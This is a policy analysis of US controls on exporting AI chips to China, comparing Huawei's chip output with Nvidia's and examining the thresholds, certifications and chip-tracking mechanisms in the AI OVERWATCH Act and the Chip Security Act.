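Huawei, which designs the Ascend line, is China's leading designer of AI chips. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Nvidia will produce about 25 times as much computing power as Huawei in 2026. The full Epoch AI report behind that figure measures output in "H100-equivalents", a chip's processing performance divided by that of Nvidia's H100. Huawei's expected 1.5 million chips would equal 880,000 H100s, while Nvidia's 5.9 million would equal 23 million. Huawei's output would therefore be under 4 percent of Nvidia's, or 6 percent at the upper end of Epoch's uncertainty range.

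Huawei's AI chip production is limited mainly by its supply of high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips placed right beside the processor. Chinese factories are only starting to make this memory in volume. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* had already forecast that SMIC, the Chinese company that makes Huawei's processors, would stop being the bottleneck. Epoch expects Huawei to use up its stock of foreign memory in 2026. With only Chinese memory, Huawei would make about a million H100-equivalents in 2028, or 1 percent of Nvidia's expected output that year. In an optimistic case for 2030, in which China can produce 18 times as much of this memory as in 2026, Huawei would make 12 to 18 million, still well below what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

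These are forecasts, built on estimates of factory output that Huawei doesn't publish. Epoch has tested the picture against something visible from space. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, studied a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia that is among the largest in China. They worked in this order:

1. They counted and measured the cooling units on the roofs in satellite images. The heat that those units can remove gives the power the computers can draw, up to 286 megawatts across four buildings.
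2. They looked for signs of use, such as water vapor above the cooling towers and the blur of moving fans, and judged three of the four buildings to be running.
3. They filled those buildings with the chips Huawei had been selling about four months before each one opened.

The estimated total is about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones, which together equal about 81,000 H100s, with a 90 percent interval of 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents. That is about 7 percent of the computing power of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data center, and the top of the interval is about 12 percent. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, once a fifth building opens.

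Satellites cannot show which chips are inside the site, so the third step is an inference from sales. The conversion may also overstate the performance of Huawei's chips. It counts a 910C as 0.76 of an H100, but McGuire cites DeepSeek researchers who found 60 percent in practice, which would put the site closer to 64,000 H100 equivalents. One site also cannot represent all of China, because China could spread its chips over many smaller sites, and Cottier and Bye think two other sites may match or slightly exceed Horinger.

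The site suggests that China is not short of land, buildings or electricity. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) reports more than 24 gigawatts of data centers of all kinds in China and 56 in the United States. China's total is over 40 percent of the American one, far more than its share of AI computing power, although published estimates of Chinese capacity differ by a factor of 15. China most likely lacks enough chips. Cottier and Bye plausibly attribute Huawei's lag to export controls, but they mean controls on chipmaking equipment and memory as well as on finished chips. The ban on selling Nvidia chips would matter much less if Huawei could buy the machines and memory it needs to make substitutes.

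DeepSeek's experience shows both the weakness of Huawei's Ascend chips and their growing use. Huawei sent engineers to help DeepSeek train a model called R2 on the chips, but they could not complete a training run, according to Epoch AI, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software around Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented. Running a finished model is easier than training one, and Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already run popular models and are beginning to train some. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that claim is plausible. DeepSeek now plans a large Ascend order for a one-gigawatt data center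 in Inner Mongolia, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*.

### What 900,000 H200s would add

The January 2026 cap would allow nearly 900,000 H200-equivalents, which Khawam describes as roughly twice China's expected domestic production for the year. The accuracy of that comparison depends on which chips count as domestic.

The H200 has about the same total processing performance (TPP) as the H100 and differs mainly in its memory, so 900,000 H200s are about 900,000 H100-equivalents. A Chinese Ascend 910C counts as 0.76 H100-equivalents and an Ascend 950 as about 0.5. Epoch's figure of 1.5 million chips for 2026 includes 990,000 of the 950 series with memory that Chinese factories could supply, or roughly 500,000 H100-equivalents. Of those, only 240,000 have Chinese high-bandwidth memory. McGuire's middle estimate is a million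 chips, half 910Cs and half 950s, or 630,000 H100-equivalents (500,000 × 0.76 + 500,000 × 0.5). His high estimate is double that.

| Chinese production in 2026 | H100-equivalents (approx.) | 900,000 H200s as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, all Huawei chips | 880,000 | 1.0 |
| Epoch AI, only chips with Chinese memory of any kind | 500,000 | 1.8 |
| Epoch AI, only chips with Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 120,000 | 7.5 |
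| McGuire, middle estimate | 630,000 | 1.4 |
| McGuire, high estimate | 1,260,000 | 0.7 |

"Roughly twice" is therefore fair if one excludes the chips Huawei builds with stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory. If one counts all of Huawei's chips, the cap would about double China's new supply for the year. Including smaller Chinese chipmakers such as Cambricon, which the table omits, would lower all the multiples somewhat. The table also doesn't account for software and memory speed, where the H200 is stronger than most Ascend chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* cautions that peak operations per second are only part of what makes a chip useful.

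Selling China all 900,000 chips allowed under the cap would add only about a third to its existing stock, which ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* puts at 2.5 to 2.8 million H100-equivalents. Those sales would be about 4 percent of Nvidia's output for 2026. Beijing has let in only a small part of what Washington approved, so the calculation shows the most the policy permits and doesn't measure its effect on Chinese AI so far.

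### The case for selling

Sacks argues that tight controls have backfired by taking revenue from American companies and driving customers to Huawei and Cambricon. He would rather have Chinese AI run on American chips because that would leave Washington with leverage. Nvidia makes a similar argument and adds that sales abroad pay for research at home. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said on a podcast that China already has enough computing power for frontier AI, because AI is a "parallel computing problem" and China can use more of its weaker chips.

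Huang's claim that China already has enough computing power does not fit the production figures. Nvidia's B300 is nearly seven times as powerful on paper as Huawei's Ascend 950, so Huawei would need to make many more chips than Nvidia to match it, but it makes only about a quarter as many. The claim also conflicts with Sacks's argument that American chips give Washington leverage over China, since they would give it little if China already had enough computing power.

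Losing sales to China could in principle reduce Nvidia's research budget, but the recent accounts give this argument less support. McGuire says that China provided 20 to 25 percent of Nvidia's revenue before the controls, a share that would be an enormous sum at Nvidia's present size. He also says, however, that Nvidia can barely meet American demand. As long as that is true, Nvidia could sell most of the chips meant for China to someone else, so its research budget would hardly change.

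The claim that bans build up Huawei has real support, some of it from people who think the controls are working. Epoch's report describes how this could happen. Nvidia's software became good partly because the best AI companies used it for their most demanding work and reported the problems they found. Export controls push Chinese companies to use Huawei's Ascend chips, and their complaints could improve Huawei's software in the same way, which would attract more users and produce more complaints. Epoch calls this process nascent and notes that Chinese labs still choose Nvidia when they can get it. A Huawei executive went much further, saying that Chinese chip companies have largely overcome the American curbs, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*, but he was promoting his company's products.

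McGuire replies that Huawei is falling further behind and that its weakness is evidence for the controls. He calculates that three million H200s, far more than the January cap allows, would give China more computing power in 2026 than it could otherwise make in any year before 2028 or 2029. Split among four companies, the chips would let each build a data center nearly three times the size of the largest operating when he wrote, though Colossus 2 is now larger than any of those four would be. He argues that no policy on selling AI chips to China can be "simultaneously permissive, implementable, enforceable, and protective of US national security," so the United States should sell none.

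Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in the first Trump administration, calls China's lack of advanced chips the "central bottleneck" that keeps it from overtaking the United States. He told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that Chinese scientists say the same, and quoted one who thought the gap might be widening. The doubts that Egan and Sanders of CNAS raised about verification also apply to using chips as leverage, because Washington would need to know where the chips are and who is using them.

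Sacks's leverage is also weak because chips keep working for years after delivery, so Washington can threaten only to withhold future shipments. The Chinese government has prepared for that threat by making companies buy domestic chips alongside imported ones. Wei Shaojun of the China Semiconductor Industry Association told state media in January 2026 that China imports chips "to catch up better" and that its determination to innovate independently would not waver. If the government guarantees Huawei customers whether or not American chips are available, American sales take little business from Huawei.

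The effect of selling H200s to China depends largely on whether they replace Huawei chips or add to China's supply. For now they mostly add to it, because memory supply limits how many chips Huawei can make, and Chinese companies want more than Huawei can provide. Sacks's case for sales would be stronger if Huawei had chips it could not sell, since H200s would then take customers from it. McGuire expects Chinese demand to grow faster than Chinese production, which would worsen the shortage.

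## The AI OVERWATCH Act: congressional review of chip sales

The AI OVERWATCH Act would forbid the Commerce Department from licensing sales of the most powerful AI chips to China and a few other countries. For weaker chips, Commerce would have to justify each sale to Congress in advance. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, sponsored the bill, and the committee approved it on January 21, 2026, by 42 votes to 2, with one member voting present. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced a Senate version on April 30 with two other Republicans and three Democrats, including Elizabeth Warren. The defense bill that congressional negotiators released on December 8 contains a third, apparently milder version.

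The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), S. 4456, is the most useful version to study closely because it contains nearly all the provisions that the later version kept or dropped. It would add a new section to the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA). It names China (with Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia as countries of concern, and the secretary of state could add others that are under a US arms embargo. The license requirement would apply to any buyer that is located or headquartered in one of these countries, or whose ultimate parent company is headquartered there, so a Chinese company could not avoid it by ordering through a subsidiary in Malaysia.

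### Covered and restricted chips

S. 4456 sorts data-center chips into two classes. A covered chip needs a license, and Commerce must notify Congress before granting one. A restricted chip is a covered chip that is also powerful or new enough to meet a second set of tests, and Commerce must refuse every application for it. Meeting any one test in a column is enough:

| Type of test | Covered chip | Restricted chip |
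|---|---|---|
| Total processing performance (TPP) | 4,800 or more | 21,000 or more |
| TPP with performance density | TPP of 2,400 and density of 1.6, or TPP of 1,600 and density of 3.2 | TPP of 1,600 and density of 21 |
| Data speed, in gigabytes per second | Memory 1,400, links to other chips 1,100, or the two together 1,700 | None |
| Date | None | First marketed after January 1, 2026, and meets any of the TPP or density tests for a covered chip |

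The bill takes its processing tests for covered chips from BIS's existing entry 3A090, merging the four rows into three. The data-speed tests are new, since 3A090 has no test for memory bandwidth. A chip is also covered if BIS classifies it under 3A090 or 4A090, or if it is "functionally equivalent or substantially similar" to one that is. Both classes exclude ordinary central processors and chips that are neither designed nor marketed for data centers.

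The 21,000 threshold is the ceiling BIS set in January 2026 to allow exports of the H200 and AMD's MI325X. Banks and his cosponsors therefore accepted the administration's division between the two groups of chips but wanted to write it into law.

The date test is meant to prevent another chip like the H20, which was designed to fall just under a limit. Oddly, it would ban a chip launched in 2027 with a TPP of 5,000 but still allow licensed sales of the H200, which has three times as much. This makes some sense because the H200 will not improve, so each year it will fall further behind the chips that American companies use. China could also buy only designs already on the market at the start of 2026.

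### Classifying the H20, the H200 and a Blackwell chip

Nvidia's published specifications are enough to classify its main chips. The H20 and H200 both use a die of about 814 square millimeters. The B200, from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, joins two dies of roughly 800 square millimeters each, so its density is an estimate.

| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Memory speed (GB/s) | Class under S. 4456 |
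|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,370 | 2,370 ÷ 814 = 2.9 | 4,000 | Covered, through memory speed alone |
| H200 | 15,830 | 15,830 ÷ 814 = 19.4 | 4,800 | Covered |
| B200 | 36,000 | 36,000 ÷ 1,600 = about 22 | 8,000 | Restricted |

The H20 meets none of the processing tests. Its TPP is far below 4,800 and 30 points short of 2,400, and its density is too low for the 3.2 row. But its memory bandwidth is almost three times the 1,400 gigabytes per second at which a chip is covered. Khawam, writing about the House version, thought the memory test "may" capture the H20. There is little doubt that the Senate thresholds do. Commerce would have to notify Congress of H20 sales too, although the chip falls below the thresholds in 3A090.

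The H200's TPP alone is enough to make it covered, but it is not in the restricted class because its TPP is below 21,000, its density is a little below 21, and Nvidia announced it in 2023. The B200's TPP alone is enough to make it restricted.

The density and date tests can restrict a weakened Blackwell chip even if its TPP is under the limit. In August 2025, Trump said he might let Nvidia sell China a Blackwell chip with 30 to 50 percent less performance. A 30 percent cut to the B200 leaves a TPP of 25,200, which is still restricted, while a 50 percent cut leaves 18,000, which is under the limit. If Nvidia makes the 50 percent cut by selling one die instead of two, the density stays at about 22, which is over the density limit, but narrowly enough that the exact die area would matter. If Nvidia keeps both dies and disables half the circuits, the density falls to about 11, and the chip passes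 both the TPP and density tests. It would still be restricted under the date test, because Nvidia would be marketing it for the first time after January 1, 2026.

The date test misses one design because it includes the processing tests for a covered chip but not the data-speed tests. Nvidia could launch a chip in 2027 with a TPP just under 2,400, a density below 3.2 and much faster memory than the H20, and it would be covered but not restricted. Khawam writes that under the bill "future chips cannot be designed around the rules," which is accurate for chips built to train large models but less accurate for chips meant for inference, where memory speed matters more.

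### What Commerce would have to certify

At least 30 days before approving a license for a covered chip, BIS would have to send the application and the proposed license to the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the Senate Banking Committee. If it sends them between July 10 and September 7, when members are mostly away, the period is 60 days. The papers must identify the buyer, the number and type of chips, and all the license conditions. BIS must also certify that:

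- the sale has "verifiable and enforceable mechanisms" for ensuring that the buyer has not supported, does not support and will not support the military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities of a country of concern, even indirectly, and that the US government has no information that it has or will;
- the sale will not harm the US defense industrial base, including American buyers' supply of covered chips and of parts such as high-bandwidth memory;
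- it will not harm the US lead over the buyer's country in total installed processing power;
- it will not harm US national security.

BIS must attach the analysis behind each certification and an assessment of how the sale affects American leadership in AI models, cloud services and chips. The director of national intelligence can add a competing assessment. For a country with a policy of military-civil fusion, such as China, BIS must also explain how the license conditions address that policy.

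Under the January 2026 rule, the exporter vouches for most of the safeguards. S. 4456 would require the government to do so, in much stronger terms. It is hard to see how Commerce could certify that the government has no information linking Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu or BYD to the Chinese military while the Pentagon lists all four as Chinese military companies.

Read literally, the certification about installed processing power is even harder to give, because every chip sold to China narrows the American lead slightly. An official who favored a sale could argue that a few thousand chips make no difference. That argument could be used to justify each license even though the combined sales would make a difference, and S. 4456 does not require BIS to count them together. How much the certifications would restrict sales would therefore depend on how honestly BIS applied them.

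Nobody outside the executive branch could easily correct a BIS error. The new section would be part of ECRA, which shields most licensing decisions from ordinary court review. Congress is the remaining check, and the two original versions of the bill give it different powers. In the House version, as Khawam describes it, Congress can block a sale by passing a joint resolution during the notice period. S. 4456 provides for notice and a waiting period but has no such clause.

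The omission matters because of Senate procedure. Congress can pass a law blocking a license whether or not a statute mentions the possibility, but an ordinary bill has no priority in the Senate. Under the arms-sales statute, a senator can force a vote on a resolution of disapproval, and a simple majority can pass it. With an ordinary bill to stop a chip sale, the majority leader could decline to schedule a vote, and 41 senators could block the bill by filibuster. If it did pass Congress, the president could still veto it. A 30-day window is also very short for passing an ordinary bill.

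### Canceled licenses and a freeze with no fixed end

S. 4456 would also terminate, on the day it became law, every existing license to send covered chips to buyers from countries of concern, including the H200 licenses that BIS had approved by May 2026. The bill makes no exception for chips that a customer has already paid for. It would not affect chips that had already arrived unless the owner wanted to transfer them to someone else, which would require a new license.

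BIS would then have to deny all new applications within one business day of receiving them. This freeze would end 14 days after Commerce gave Congress an "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy," a plan for staying ahead of China. Commerce would prepare the plan with the departments of Defense, Energy and State, the White House science office and the director of national intelligence.

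The bill sets no deadline for the strategy, so an administration could finish it within weeks to end the freeze and sell chips, or leave it unfinished to block sales indefinitely. The present administration favors sales, so the freeze mainly gives it an incentive to write the strategy.

In the document, Commerce would have to determine whether China would stop or reduce its efforts to make its own AI chips if it could buy American ones. David Sacks's case for selling the H200 depends heavily on the answer. Commerce would also have to compare Chinese and allied chip production and estimate, with numbers where feasible, what AI capabilities China could reach using only chips, tools and parts it makes itself. Outside researchers now disagree by large factors on these questions, and the intelligence agencies presumably have better data. But Commerce would be judging its own policy, and the bill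 does not require it to publish the result.

BIS also could not change the bill's technical thresholds until 24 months after submitting the strategy. Even then, a change would need a majority vote of the interagency Operating Committee, 30 days' consultation with Congress, an updated strategy, and a finding that the change would not harm national security. If the bill had become law at the end of 2026 and BIS had submitted the strategy in March 2027, BIS could not have changed the thresholds until March 2029, two months after the end of Trump's term. Khawam notes the same effect in the House version.

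### An exemption for American cloud companies

One part of S. 4456 would loosen controls by letting a "trusted United States person" ship covered chips abroad without the usual licenses. The company or its subsidiary would have to keep ownership and control of the chips, and the destination could not be Hong Kong, Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. Khawam cites Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud and Oracle as the kind of company that would qualify. The exemption would include restricted chips such as Blackwell, because every restricted chip is also a covered chip.

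BIS would have 90 days to consult the public and write the standards. A trusted company would need safeguards against theft, diversion and unauthorized remote use, and would have to check who its customers are. It could not place more than half of its total processing power outside the United States, and owners based in countries of concern could hold no more than 10 percent of the company. It would also have to submit to yearly audits or attest that it complies. BIS would give preference to companies that buy from factories supporting American chipmaking, and would have to consider extending the program to companies from allied countries.

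The argument for the exemption is that licensing delays push friendly countries toward Chinese suppliers. A data center that Microsoft owns and runs in a third country also seems less likely to lose its chips to smugglers than one owned by an unknown local firm. BIS's rule of November 2026 already gives US-headquartered buyers part of this exemption in Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries. The Act's exemption would add certainty, because BIS can withdraw its rule at any time.

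### The arms-sales model and what makes it work

The House version takes its notice-and-vote procedure from the Arms Export Control Act of 1976. Under that act, the executive branch must notify Congress 30 days before it approves a major arms sale, or 15 days for NATO members and certain other allies, and Congress can block the sale by joint resolution. None of the roughly 300 resolutions so far has blocked a sale, which suggests that the procedure is a weak check. The best-known attempt came in 2019, after the first Trump administration declared an emergency to skip the review period for sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Both chambers passed three resolutions against the sales. Trump vetoed all three, and the Senate fell well short of the two-thirds it needed to override him.

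Khawam, a former State Department lawyer, argues that Congress has its real influence before the formal notice arrives. The State Department first tells the committees about a planned sale in confidence, typically 20 to 40 days ahead, depending on the weapon and the destination. Committee staff ask for classified briefings and examine the buyer and the reasons for the sale. The chair or the senior minority member can object by placing a "hold" on it. The department then negotiates, and according to a 2020 inspector general's report that Khawam cites, it "generally will not formally notify" Congress of a sale while a hold is in place. The department can also drop a sale at this stage without suffering a public defeat or embarrassing the foreign government.

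No statute makes a hold binding. In February 2025, the Trump administration overrode one and formally notified Congress of $8 billion in arms sales to Israel. The practice continues because both branches usually benefit from it. Congress can influence sales without a floor vote on each one, and the executive branch avoids public fights that might provoke Congress into passing stricter laws. After the emergency sales of 2019, for example, members of both parties threatened to abolish the emergency exception.

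The same habit might develop around chip licenses. BIS had approved 21 applications by May 2026, few enough for two committees to examine in some depth, and members of both parties on each committee care about the subject.

It is harder to see why the executive branch would honor holds on chip sales. The State Department honors holds partly to spare an allied government embarrassment, which is not a concern with a buyer like Tencent. Khawam also points out that the bill is meant to constrain an administration that rejects the policy behind it, which would make a custom based on mutual restraint harder to establish. He doubts that Congress could solve this by writing holds into law, because their value lies in being voluntary and confidential. A binding hold would also conflict with the Supreme Court's *Chadha* decision, since a single committee chair would be overruling the executive branch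 without a vote of either chamber or the president's signature.

A notice requirement could be useful even if informal holds never developed. Mast published the H200 licensing records in November 2026, six months after BIS issued the approvals. Under the bill, a chair would have the buyers' names and the proposed conditions a month before BIS approved anything. Publicity does not bind the administration either, but it is more likely to change a decision that officials have not yet made. The arms-sales statute applies only to larger deals, but S. 4456 sets no minimum, so the committees would be notified of even a license for a single server.

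### Objections and replies

Sacks objected to the bill, reposting a social media comment that described it as an attack on the president's powers and adding "Correct." The constitutional version of this objection is that Article II puts the president in charge of foreign affairs, so Congress may not supervise individual export decisions.

This is a weak argument. Presidents control civilian exports only because Congress has authorized them to, in four comprehensive statutes since 1949 by Khawam's count. Congress has also reviewed arms sales for fifty years without a court striking down the process, even though weapons are closer to the president's military and diplomatic powers than commercial chips are. A joint resolution goes to the president for signature, as *Chadha* requires. The outright ban on restricted chips also has a precedent. Another section of the Arms Export Control Act bans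 weapons exports to state sponsors of terrorism, although the president can waive it when national security requires.

S. 4456 has no such waiver, and it also lacks the arms-sales statute's emergency exception. Khawam defends omitting the exception because he can think of no emergency that would require the United States to rush advanced AI chips to China, Russia or Iran. He is more troubled by the ban's rigidity, since laws are difficult to repeal and a statutory ban can outlast the reasons for it. He would prefer to put the most powerful chips through notice and review as well, with informal holds and no emergency exception.

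His alternative keeps more flexibility, but it gives up most of the protection against a president who wants to sell Blackwell chips to China. Such a president could veto a resolution of disapproval but could not lift a ban on his own. Congress can limit the risk of an outdated ban more simply by giving it an expiration date, as the December version does.

Opponents also object to the delay the bill would cause. It would add 30 or 60 days to BIS's normal process, plus the time to write the certifications and analyses. Such a delay could be serious for an ally waiting for air-defense missiles. The harm is harder to see when the customer is a Chinese internet company, and China's own import limits have held up the H200 for much longer than the bill would. The paperwork is a more practical concern, because the staff who handle the extra applications under the January rule would also have to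 prepare a file for Congress on each one they meant to approve.

Nvidia's chief executive at the time, Jensen Huang, publicly opposed the bill, and the company has the most to lose from it. Khawam estimates that the ban would close a market worth tens of billions of dollars as new generations of chips appear. Nvidia would lose little at present, because BIS already presumes that license applications for these chips will be denied. It would lose more later if demand elsewhere weakened or a president wanted to loosen the policy. Some AI developers take the opposite view. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, has compared selling such chips to China to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea." Anthropic also competes with the Chinese developers who would use them.

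A less serious objection spread in the days before the committee vote, when about a dozen conservative influencers posted very similar attacks on the bill. Several claimed that it would let the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, "greenlight" chip sales to China. The bill would let Congress object to sales that the administration wanted to allow, but it would not let any member approve one.

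### The version in the December 2026 defense bill

The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the annual defense bill, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), on December 8, 2026. Banks announced that it included his bill, now called the Overwatch Act and with "Super Intelligence" wherever he had earlier written "artificial intelligence." The main public accounts of what the provision does are WBIW's *Banks secures inclusion of his Overwatch Act in NDAA* (2026), which carries his summary, and a Reuters story, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026). The Reuters story cites McGuire, who says the provision would ban exports of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months.

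The table sets these accounts beside S. 4456. "Unconfirmed" means that neither Banks nor Reuters mentions the provision.

| Provision | S. 4456, April 2026 | Defense bill, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on the most advanced chips | No end date | At least 18 months |
| Licenses for less advanced AI chips | Required for each export, no general licenses | Required, no blanket approvals |
| Commerce certifies to Congress that a sale will not | Aid the buyer's military or intelligence services, harm US supply, reduce the US lead in installed processing power or harm national security | Undermine US supply, divert foundry capacity, violate existing end-user or end-use rules or give unauthorized parties remote access |
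| Waiting period after notice | 30 days, 60 in summer | Unconfirmed |
| Special procedure for a vote of disapproval | None (the House version had one) | Unconfirmed |
| Existing licenses | Terminated | Unconfirmed |
| Freeze on new licenses | Until 14 days after the strategy | Unconfirmed |
| National strategy | Required | Required, renamed |
| Exemption for trusted US cloud companies | Yes | Unconfirmed |

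The bill retains congressional review at least as a duty to certify. Shepardson and Freifeld write that it would "give Congress power over advanced chip exports," which could mean that Congress would vote on sales or only that it would be told about them in advance. The second is more likely, because Banks's own April bill had no voting procedure and he does not claim one now.

The termination of existing licenses has probably been dropped. Banks says that the December provision writes the January H200 rule into law, and it would be strange to do that while canceling the licenses that BIS issued under the same rule. This is an inference from his description of the bill, and a short announcement can leave things out. The status of the cloud exemption is less clear. The exemption would not conflict with anything else in the summary, so its absence there is little evidence either way.

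Of the provisions both accounts describe, the certifications changed the most. WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) shows that Banks was already describing them in the December terms in mid-July, before the final negotiations between the chambers. The new certifications closely follow those the January rule already requires from exporters. To license H200 sales to Tencent under the April text, Commerce would have to certify that it had no information that Tencent supports the Chinese military. Under the December terms, it would have to certify that the sale breaks no existing rule on buyers and uses, and BIS has already approved sales to Tencent under those rules. The later version would make the government vouch for what exporters now certify, but it would probably not stop such a sale.

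The ban on the most advanced chips is the firmer part. BIS could drop its presumption of denial for Blackwell chips in a day, as it did for the H200. But if the president signs the defense bill by the end of December 2026, he could not allow those sales before about mid-2028 without a new act of Congress. Unless Congress extends the ban, his administration could then decide again in the months before his term ends in January 2029.

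## The Chip Security Act: checking where exported chips are

The Chip Security Act would require exporters of advanced AI chips to have a reliable way to detect whether a chip has ended up in China or another country under a US arms embargo. It targets diversion after a lawful sale, whereas the AI OVERWATCH Act concerns sales the government already knows about because the exporter has applied for a license. An export license specifies a buyer and a destination, but BIS has no routine way to tell whether the chip is still there a year later.

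Representatives Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, and Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, lead the House bill, H.R. 3447. Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the Senate version, S. 1705, in May 2025. FDD Action (2026), a Washington advocacy group, endorsed the bill, saying it would make existing controls more effective. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised text on March 26, 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) links the bill's new urgency to the indictment, a week earlier, of a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers. Bloomberg describes a voice vote, while Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act* gives the result as 42 to 0, and neither article mentions any opposition.

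The defense bill released on December 8, 2026 includes a version of the Act, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). As of December 9, neither chamber had voted on the bill.

### How the requirement changed

The U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025) would have given Commerce 180 days after enactment to require a location verification mechanism on every chip under entry 3A090, and every computer under 4A090, before export. The requirement would also have applied when an owner abroad sent the chip to another country or transferred it within the same one. Because 3A090 also covers some very powerful chips made for other uses, the bill would have included gaming cards such as Nvidia's RTX 4090, whose TPP is about 5,300.

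A July 2025 redraft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), extended the deadline to one year and changed "outfitted with" to "secured by." The second change matters because a chip can be secured by something that is not on the chip, such as a visiting inspector.

The version that Huizenga offered as an amendment to the House defense bill in June 2026 goes further in that direction. Under Huizenga's amendment, Commerce would first study the options and recommend some to Congress, and only then write a rule. An acceptable mechanism is one that can reliably show whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to a "destination of concern," meaning a country under a US arms embargo or another that Commerce names. The amendment lists these possibilities:

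- periodic on-site audits or inventories at the approved location;
- periodic attestations that all the chips are accounted for, from a company that is based in the United States or that Commerce considers reliable;
- response-time checks by a trusted server, which the amendment calls "ping-based location verification";
- any other method that gives Commerce "significant confidence" that the chip has not been diverted.

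Commerce could choose different mechanisms for different regions and companies. For example, it could accept attestations from Microsoft for a data center that Microsoft runs, but require response-time checks from a little-known reseller in a country where smuggling is common.

The table compares the three versions. "Not reported" means that the press accounts of December 8 and 9 do not mention the point.

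| | S. 1705, May 2025 | Huizenga's amendment, June 2026 | Defense bill, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 3A090, 4A090 and related entries | Similar entries, but only data-center products; no ordinary processors or network switches | Data-center AI chips |
| Mechanism | Location verification | Any that reliably shows diversion | One that can verify diversion |
| Study before the rule | None | Report to Congress within 210 days | Not reported |
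| Proposed rule | None required | Within 270 days | Not reported |
| Requirement in force | Within 180 days | Within one year | Not reported |
| Reports to BIS | Mandatory, on credible information that a chip has moved, changed users or been tampered with | Optional, when a mechanism cannot confirm that a chip has not been diverted | Not reported |
| Waiver | None | By Commerce, after consulting State, Defense and Energy and giving Congress 30 days' notice | Not reported |

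If the president had signed the June text on December 31, 2026, Commerce would have had to send Congress its report by July 29, 2027, propose a rule by September 27 and issue a final rule by the end of the year. That would have left 95 days to collect public comments and finish a rule for the whole industry, which is fast for a federal agency.

The wording also weakened between March and June. The March committee text, quoted at length in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), required mechanisms "to the maximum extent practicable" and a final rule that "includes" a duty to report failed checks. Under the June text, the mechanisms had only to be consistent with Commerce's own recommendations, and the final rule "may include" a reporting duty. An administration that disliked the Act could therefore comply by recommending yearly attestations and leaving out the reporting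 duty. Violating whatever rule Commerce wrote would carry the ordinary criminal and civil penalties for breaking export controls.

The waiver would be hard to use. Commerce would have to find that the mechanisms place an undue burden on American competitiveness, that they are inconsistent with national security, and that its other export-control powers have not dealt with the problem of competing foreign chips. It would need all three findings, along with a "detailed quantitative analysis" for Congress. Because Huawei's output is so far below Nvidia's, Commerce would struggle to show in 2027 that foreign competition is a problem. It would also have little reason to seek a waiver, since it could reach much the same result by choosing a lenient mechanism.

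The December text seems to follow the June approach. 부산일보's *美 국방수권법안에 반도체 3법… 삼성·SK 기존 중국공장 예외* (2026) reports that exported data-center AI chips would need a security mechanism for checking whether they have been diverted, and that the requirement could extend to the American chips Korean companies buy. Reuters describes the measure as new requirements for businesses to track their chips. In mid-November, when negotiators were still working on the defense bill, Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) described the Act as a choice between inspections, company attestations and response-time checks, which matches June's list. The most important question is whether the final text makes reporting mandatory, because the checks would do little for BIS if nobody had to report failures.

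### Measuring distance by response time

The response-time check is the only listed mechanism that is new to export control. ASF and GeoComply's *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls* predicts that it would become the main method even though companies could choose inspections instead. GeoComply sells location-checking technology, so it has an interest in that outcome, but the prediction is reasonable because inspectors must travel to every site, while a server can check thousands of chips in a day.

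The method relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. It needs a landmark, which is a trusted server at a known address, and a secret digital key stored inside the chip. The check then runs as follows:

1. The landmark sends the chip a challenge, a long random number that it has never used before, and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends the signature back.
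3. The landmark stops the clock when the reply arrives and checks the signature against the chip's public key, which the manufacturer has on file. A valid signature shows that this particular chip answered this particular challenge.
4. The landmark converts the delay into a maximum distance.

The signal has to go out and come back, so the chip can be no farther away than a signal could travel in half the measured time:

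distance ≤ (round-trip time × signal speed) ÷ 2

Light travels through ordinary optical fiber at about 200,000 kilometers per second. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds (0.01 seconds), the chip is within 0.01 × 200,000 ÷ 2 = 1,000 kilometers. A stricter calculation would use the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300,000 kilometers per second, which gives 1,500 kilometers.

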